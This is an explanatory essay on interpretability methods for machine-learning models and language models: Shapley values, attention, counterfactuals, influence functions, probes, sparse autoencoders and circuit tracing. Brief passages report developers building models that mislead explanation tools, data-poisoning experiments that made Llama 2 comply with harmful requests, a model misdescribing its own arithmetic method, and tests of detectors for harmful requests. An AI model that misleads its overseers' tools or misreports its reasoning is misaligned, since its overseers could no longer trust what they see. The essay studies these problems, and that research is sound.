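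Some researchers fill the gaps with realistic values from a generative model they train to complete partial inputs. This avoids the impossible applicants but makes the explanation depend on another complicated model that also needs checking. Developers can also exploit odd inputs deliberately. Günther and colleagues point to several studies in which a developer built a model to mislead explanation methods.

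### Correlated features

If age and length of employment rise together, the obvious way to avoid impossible applicants is to draw the missing values only from people who share the applicant's known values. Averaging the model's output over these draws gives the conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which Lundberg and Lee started from. An example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows a surprising consequence of using this function.

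Suppose a model is f = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, equals x₁ for 90% of people. For someone with both features at 1, the interventional method gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Under the conditional method, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because x₁ is probably 1 too. The Shapley values are then 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

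*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that this is a mistake, because attribution concerns which inputs cause the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, and x₂ has no effect on that output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) presents the opposing case. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's postcode and x₂ is their ethnicity. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should get a zero for ethnicity, but an investigator who suspects that postcode is standing in for ethnicity may well prefer the 0.2.

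The conditional method requires a further model of how the features depend on one another. The interventional method again evaluates the model on impossible applicants, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some combinations of features may not be physically possible. The two methods agree when features are independent, as they were at the two banks, but many features on real application forms are correlated. Reporting a feature's Shapley value without naming the value function therefore omits a choice that can change the result.

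### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every set of features, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. If each token is a feature, a prompt of 300 tokens has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets.

Guo and colleagues argue that current methods can't meet the explanation requirements that financial regulators set for language models, partly because the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. That growth alone doesn't establish their conclusion, because one can approximate the values by averaging each feature's contribution over random orders of the features. Quadrupling the number of orders roughly halves the typical error. For models built from decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly, which is one reason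 SHAP suits tabular data so well.

Language models have no such shortcut, and they can give a different answer to the same prompt each time, so v(S) is partly random. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares several ways to handle this. Storing the first answer for each set of words and reusing it preserves Shapley's four conditions and saves time, but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Running each set several times and averaging the results gives more stable scores but takes more computation. Considering only a sliding window of neighbouring features takes less computation, but no longer guarantees the four conditions, which are the main reason to choose Shapley values.

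Another approach, FastSHAP, trains a second network to predict the scores directly. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes it in a study of models that answer questions about images, where the players are the words of the question and the pieces of the image. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later explanation takes little. But the explanation is now a prediction about an approximation, and an error in the second network is hard to tell apart from a fact about the model being explained.

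### Attention weights

The attention weights in a language model look like ready-made importance scores for tokens, because the model uses them in its own computation. At each layer of a transformer, the standard design for these models, every token receives information from other tokens. The layer computes an attention weight αₜ for each token t, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the mixture Σ αₜvₜ, where vₜ is a list of numbers that carries token t's information.

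In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this reading. They found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and that quite different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so changing them afterwards showed less than it seemed to. They trained whole models to find alternative weights, and argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. A later review by Bibal and colleagues concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task, with better results for grammar than for other tasks.

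Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) recount this dispute in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* and then work out the mathematics for a single-layer transformer. In their formula, a token's effect on the output depends on its vₜ as well as its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if its vₜ has no effect on the output, while one with a weight of 0.1 can decide the answer if its vₜ has a large effect. The weight also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. The formulas they derive for gradients and LIME include both the effect of vₜ and its sign.

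They illustrate the difference with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, applied to "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All seven scoring methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but the two based on attention ranked "popular" above it. Only LIME and one gradient method showed that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. Attention is easier to interpret in a model with a single layer. In a deep model, each token has already absorbed information from its neighbours by the second layer, so a high weight on "popular" there may reflect other words instead.

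### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists how often the methods contradict one another. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most were concerned when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

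Krishna and colleagues then measured how much LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods disagree. On a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On a news classifier, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score large patches, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings), whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

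Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a simple linear method, on the same data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it may increase with a model's complexity. This is weak evidence that more capable models are harder to explain, because all of these models were tiny compared with current language models and the trend could have other causes.

In a follow-up study of how practitioners choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or reported no rule at all. When one of two conflicting explanations came from KernelSHAP, participants picked it about two-thirds of the time, but the experiment does not show that it was right that often.

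### One method on equally accurate models

Feature scores can also differ when the method stays the same and the model changes. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. Scores mostly agreed between models of the same type, and the disagreements arose between different types, such as a set of decision trees and a linear model. In one illustration, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the SHAP scores attribute this mainly to prior convictions for the trees and mainly to age for the linear model.

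Feature scores can differ even between models of the same type. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in a random element, such as their starting numbers or the order in which they saw the data. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes gave the same answer but had different features scored as important. On tabular data, the starting numbers generally caused the most disagreement. Apicella and colleagues note that different scores don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

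These results do not show that SHAP misdescribed any of the models. Shapley values depend only on the function a model computes and on the data, so two models that gave every possible input the same score would get identical explanations. But because SHAP explains the score, models that make the same decisions can get different explanations if their scores differ. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 approves exactly the same applicants as the strict bank's x₁·x₂, but its Shapley values for the successful applicant are 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.375 and 0.375 for the strict bank.

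The size of the problem also varies. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula and trained five accurate models on them. The models' average Shapley values differed, and in two models the order of importance changed. But only two features swapped places, and their correct values were close, at 24 and 25. Every model ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second. A bank could accept differences this small. The problem is more serious for the defendant whose risk score comes from age in one model and from convictions in another, because the explanation depends on which model was chosen, and accuracy did not settle that choice.

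### How much of the fault lies in the reading

Sarpong and Commey defend the methods by arguing that most of these failures come from using a score to answer the wrong question. A gradient is correct about tiny changes, and a Shapley value is correct about averages over a stated comparison group. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley's rule splits the credit equally, because neither feature raises the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and no further fact about the function would settle it.

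On this view, two methods contradict each other only if they use the same baseline, value function and output, and much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured would not count as contradiction. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state these choices in a ten-item checklist and to rule out sampling error before reporting a disagreement as real.

The defence also fits what the methods do well. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data confirmed this, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The exact scores and the baseline didn't matter, because the engineers used the explanation as a lead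 that they could check in another way.

The defence is weaker for loan letters, which recipients usually can't check. It explains why scores depend on the baseline and why methods disagree, but a LIME ranking that changes from one run to the next isn't the right answer to any question, and neither is a score that depends on the model's outputs for people who couldn't exist. The two banks' letters are an even harder case because they contained no error, yet a careful reader who knew the method, the comparison group and the value function still wouldn't know whether taking on debt would lead to the applicant being refused the loan.

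## Counterfactual and training-example explanations

A counterfactual explanation would have shown the difference between the two banks. The strict bank could truthfully write to its successful applicant, "We would have refused you if your debt had been high," but the lenient bank could not, because it refuses only people with both a low income and high debt. Such a letter describes what the model does with one other input rather than scoring features, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running that input.

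### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, including approvals. An explanation of this kind describes what the model would have returned if some features had different values and the rest stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter et al. hoped that these explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to describe the model's inner workings.

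Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual with the same kind of procedure that trains a model, except that they keep the weights w fixed and adjust the input:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real form, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two forms. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises changes to the real form. The search solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

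They suggest measuring distance by adding up |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median on feature k. This makes a change count for less on a feature where people differ a lot. Using absolute rather than squared changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The search can get stuck at a point that no small adjustment improves, even though a closer counterfactual exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues restart it from several random points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee finding the closest one. Günther and colleagues call the nearest point with a different decision a strong counterfactual and any point with a different decision a weak one. A strong counterfactual implies that every closer input gets the same decision as the applicant,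 while a weak one establishes only the decision at that point. Practical search methods guarantee at most a weak counterfactual, and the recipient of a letter can't tell which kind it contains.

### Two routes to one loan

The earlier points-based loan model subtracts 2 points per thousand of debt if income is below 40,000. It refused an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, who had 40 points and needed 50. The bank could truthfully send either of these explanations:

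- With a debt of 5,000 and the same income, we would have approved you.
- With an income of 40,000 and the same debt, we would have approved you.

The applicant learns from the first letter that paying off 5,000 is enough, but not that income matters. They learn from the second that a pay rise of 10,000 is enough, but not that the model would then ignore their debt, so they might pay some off unnecessarily. Even someone who received both letters could be refused again if they did half of each, because an income of 35,000 and a debt of 7,500 gives only 45 points.

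Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure. In money, the debt change is smaller, at 5,000 against 10,000 for income. But suppose each change is divided by the median absolute deviation of its variable, which is 12,000 for income and 4,000 for debt. The income change is then about 0.83 and the debt change 1.25, so the order reverses. A bank can therefore choose the measure that gives the explanation it prefers, without writing anything false.

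Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen to suit the circumstances of the case. That works well for a simple model, where two sentences cover most of what matters. With 20 interacting features, there may be hundreds of possible counterfactuals, and somebody has to decide which ones to show the applicant.

### Changes people cannot make, and advice that expires

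Some counterfactual explanations describe impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured the size of the changes with a simple squared distance, the search set race, coded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

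With race restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactual for one black student changed the student's race to white and raised their grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, far outside the normal range. With the MAD-based distance, the counterfactual for the same student also changed race to white, but it raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and left grades unchanged.

A counterfactual that changes a student's race is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. An explanation that omits race doesn't show that the prediction was independent of it. For example, the same network's final explanations for white students mentioned only the exam score. A bank could make its letters more practical by limiting the search to features that people can change, but this would hide such evidence.

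When a person changes one feature, others may change too. The method of Wachter and colleagues treats features as independent because it is hard to model accurately how they affect one another. An applicant who changes jobs to earn 40,000 also goes back to zero years of employment, so a model that uses both features may still reject the application.

The advice also holds only for the current model. Suppose the bank retrains its model on new data and the income threshold moves from 40,000 to 42,000. The applicant who spent a year getting to 40,000 is back at 40 points. The nearest counterfactual is the most vulnerable because it lies right at the boundary between refusal and approval, so even a small shift can undo it. Aiming further past the boundary is safer, but the applicant then has to do more than the current model requires.

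### What counts as a small change to a text

Free text, unlike tabular data, has no columns in which to measure the distance between an input and its counterfactual. In the exam question about temple mounds, deleting the eight words that report the professor's choice of B restores the right answer, so the deletion is a valid counterfactual. Inserting "not" before "B" might have the same effect and is the smallest change if distance is the number of altered words, but it reverses the professor's opinion. Paraphrasing the whole question would alter nearly every word, yet it is the smallest change if distance is difference in meaning. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without agreeing.

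Counterfactuals are also harder to search for in text. The optimiser moves in small numerical steps, but words, like race, are discrete. Wachter and colleagues could try both values of race in two runs, whereas a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible replacements, so any practical search will return a weak counterfactual. Someone also has to decide what counts as a different output, which is easy for a multiple-choice answer and hard for an essay.

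### Influence and similarity

A counterfactual can also concern the training data. A developer may want to know which documents led a chatbot to make a false claim, or a bank may want to know which past borrowers' records led its model to reject a loan applicant. The direct test is to remove a training example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but this takes a full training run for every example.

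Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats removal as a small change of weighting. Each of N examples contributes 1/N of the average training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and removing an example lowers its share to zero. Apart from that factor of 1/N, the influence of training example z on an output q is

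I(z, q) = ∇L(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

where θ* is the trained weights and L is the loss on one example. Reading from the right, ∇L(θ*, z) is the direction in which the weights would tend to move if z no longer counted. H describes the curvature of the average loss, and its inverse converts that tendency into the movement that the rest of the data would allow. The first term converts the movement into a change in the loss on q. A large positive score means that removing z should make the model worse at producing q.

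The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing training examples and retraining. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so methods for large models have to approximate it.

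Similarity search takes much less computation. It returns the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the current text. But these examples may not have affected the output, and the search can miss examples that did. Madsen and colleagues use similarity search to link Steerling's outputs to 11 billion chunks of training text, and call it "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". When they used stored chunks as queries, the top ten results included the chunk itself 96.8% of the time. That figure measures how well the search works, not whether the chunks it finds influenced an output.

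A passage that states a fact may have little influence on whether the model gets that fact right. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens of text. Their influence method, TrackStar, was better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. They measured each passage's effect by training the model on it for one more step. Many of the influential passages only made certain names or types of answer more likely in general. Influential passages and passages that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models trained on more text.

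In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned (trained further) two models of about 7 billion weights on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then looked for the sources of the models' harmful answers. On one model, Llama 2, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, while similarity search did so 97.7% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, one influence method gave most of the credit to tips on recycling paper, while similarity search gave it to instructions for stealing someone's identity.

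The test favours similarity search because it counts any example of the right category as correct, without checking the effect of removing it. The influence methods' failure is still hard to dismiss, because the harmful examples did cause the behaviour as a group. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, but with only 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone.

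### How accurate influence estimates are

The standard way to test the accuracy of influence estimates is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and measure how well the estimates predict the order of the resulting outputs. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this test to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 400 retrained copies and 50 test passages.

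| Method | How it estimates influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Calculates the gradient through every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates the training run in a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Applies the influence formula to the final model, with an approximate H | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Does the same with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced the method at the top of the table. The method holds all the random choices in training fixed, so that only the data can change the result. On Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, its estimates scored 0.97 for the removal of a random 1% of the fine-tuning data, while two older methods did no better than guessing. The score falls as more data is removed, because the method assumes that the effects of removing each example simply add up.

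Some of the older methods' poor scores could come from the test itself, because retraining on the same data with a different random start gives a different model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of noise to signal and R is the number of retrainings per subset. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, enough to cut the score by more than half with a single retraining. For GPT-2 it was 0.39, which would lower the score by only about 15%, too little to explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.26.

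Influence estimates are also less reliable when training documents repeat the same information. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss such groups. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model invented functions that it could have learned only from specific documents. With one document per function, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because each function had a unique name.

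Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to two fixable design choices. The methods average a score over a whole document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so the tokens it has learned best add almost nothing to the score. Removing that factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens increased recall of the right documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped on an existing set of real facts, where deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%.

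Facts that a model learns from ordinary text remain difficult to trace to specific training sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, retrained small GPT-2-type models and kept the cases where the model no longer got the answer right. They then checked whether influence estimates for the original model identified the relevant sentences. For the pattern in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were relevant, but for facts the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may be real causes of the answer, since a model is more likely to answer "Paris" if the word appears often in its training text.

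MAGIC, the most accurate method, is also the hardest to use. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output it explains. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) studies how to reduce this computation when there are many outputs. MAGIC also needs saved copies of the model from throughout training. Quirke and colleagues note that the public has only the final weights of models such as Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can use MAGIC only to study their own fine-tuning.

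Most of these tests use short answers or the loss on a given passage. A chatbot's long answer may take its facts from some documents and its style from others. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that open-ended text like this may not correspond to any single training example, so there is no practical ground truth for checking an explanation.

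## Explanations from a model's internal activity

Feature scores, counterfactuals and influence estimates reveal little about what happens between a model's input and its output. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers exactly, but it is hard to work out what they mean and which of them the model uses.

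### What a probe can read

To train a probe, a researcher collects some prompts that have a certain property and some that don't, runs the model on all of them and records the activity h at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a simple classifier, usually

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activity, b is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, until p is high for the prompts with the property and low for the others. Since w has one number for each number in h, it picks out a direction in the space of possible activity. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activity contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

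The model may not use the information that a probe detects. In the hint experiments, a probe could easily learn to detect whether a prompt mentions a professor's choice, but it would work just as well on the many questions where the hint didn't change the model's answer. Madsen and colleagues object to probes in general for the same reason, since probes show only what someone can decode from the model's activity.

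Even when we know that a model represents some information, that information can be hard to use. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites experiments by Basu and colleagues in which language models gave wrong answers even though their activity represented the relevant facts almost perfectly. Several post-hoc tools did not reliably bring those facts into the output.

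To test whether a model uses a property, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w, or add more of it (called steering), and see whether the output changes. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the result can depend on how strongly they apply the direction. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, however, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards a third, unrelated one. He searched for these directions deliberately, so ordinary ones may have more consistent effects. Even so, a successful intervention at one strength doesn't establish what a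 direction means at another.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only the properties that someone thought to label. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to discover a model's concepts without a predefined list. The usual motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which Yang assumes. A layer with 4,000 neurons can't represent a million concepts with one neuron each, but its 4,000-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. If a model stores its concepts along such directions, each neuron will contribute to many unrelated concepts, and the directions will be easier to interpret than the neurons.

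A sparse autoencoder takes the activity x and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has many more entries than x, one for each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, so that only a few are active on each token, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

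At first the features are only numbered columns. A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Another language model can then use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's interpretability score. Steering, which means setting a feature's activity artificially, provides a causal check. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

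Neither objective requires the features to be the ones the model uses. The reconstructions also omit some of the model's activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the best reconstructions of the time usually made a language model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This is a rough extrapolation about older autoencoders, but it suggests that the missing activity contributed substantially to the model's predictions.

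The sparsity penalty can create features that the model doesn't have. Suppose a bank's network represents high income and low debt as two directions at right angles, and an applicant with both has a strength of 1 along each. If every feature's direction has length 1, as is usual, two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same activity with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If most applicants in the data have both advantages, the autoencoder does better by learning a "good applicant" feature, and a researcher would give it a sensible label even though the network represents income and debt separately.

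### How much comes from the autoencoder

If autoencoders found a model's own components, training one twice should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them matched. The features could still be real if the model has far more concepts than any autoencoder can hold and each run finds a different selection of them.

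Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on artificial data whose true features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activation at random values. They did this on real language models, whose true features are unknown. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the random versions scored 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for predicting a property from a few features, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour. This is the kind of control proposed in the dead-salmon argument, except that it randomises the tool instead of the model.

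The result may mean that autoencoders learn little about the model, that the standard tests are too easy to show what autoencoders do learn, or some of both. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the second explanation. It describes autoencoders trained to keep a component's input and output features sparse, along with the connections between them. These connections were sparser in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, so training does create structure that a suitable test can detect.

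In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested methods for detecting harmful requests, including some disguised in ways the training examples didn't cover. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, while a detector based on a single autoencoder feature did much worse. A detector combining about 20 features did well enough on familiar kinds of request but was still clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known danger, but weaker evidence against using them to find a danger nobody has thought of, where there are no labels to train a probe on. The team still gave autoencoders a lower priority, as part of a broader move that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn away from ambitious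 reverse-engineering.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next. For that, researchers look for circuits, and Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku mapped them with attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features drive which. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the neurons in each layer will contribute, using only a few active features at a time. Anthropic's had 30 million features.
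2. Run the prompt and hold the attention weights at the values they took.
3. For every pair of connected features, multiply the first one's activity by the strength of its connection to the second. With attention fixed, these products add up to the second feature's input, apart from an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
4. Remove the connections that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand.

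In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the main path, the researchers switched off the Texas features and inserted California ones from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A list of important words in the prompt couldn't have shown the Texas step, because "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Another graph showed the model adding two numbers by a different method from the one it described when asked.

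Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is a human judgement, so the estimate reflects plausibility as much as faithfulness, although the swaps do test particular steps. The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so a graph of the Hohokam answer might show the professor's choice feeding into the output but couldn't show why the model attended to the professor.

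The steps also involve choices, so other graphs might also have fitted. Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a tiny network on exclusive-or, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each reproduce its behaviour without the rest. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in more than 500 ways. Starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm fitted in several places.

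Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so its behaviour rules out very few circuits. A language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts should rule out far more, but the model also has vastly more parts to combine, and nobody can list all of its circuits to count how many fit its behaviour. An investigator who wants to know why the model gave an answer needs to know whether another circuit fits equally well. Someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour may not, since they can use any circuit that responds to the change.

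### Going back to neurons

With autoencoders and transcoders, researchers study a model through a second network. In 2026 several teams argued that the second network may be unnecessary because the model's own neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choices in a test of grammatical agreement.

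In October 2026, Cammarata made the boldest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the opposite view. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now attributes most such mixtures to ordinary growth in what a neuron detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final stage would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

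He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

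The 90% depends on where one draws the line. Cammarata says so himself: it moves with how many weak activations one counts and with what one considers a single thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, rely less on that kind of judgement. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron in another Qwen model, then tested what the descriptions could predict:

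- Given a description, a second model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that any repair could achieve.
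- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, also do most of the work.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier research looked mainly at what makes a neuron fire and neglected what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the writer of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool, and adds the word "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

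Whether "John" is one concept or two is debatable, and a label that says only "John" wouldn't tell a reader which John the model was representing, because that depends on the other active neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons tend to represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that adjusting neurons steers a model about as well as trained methods do, but that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

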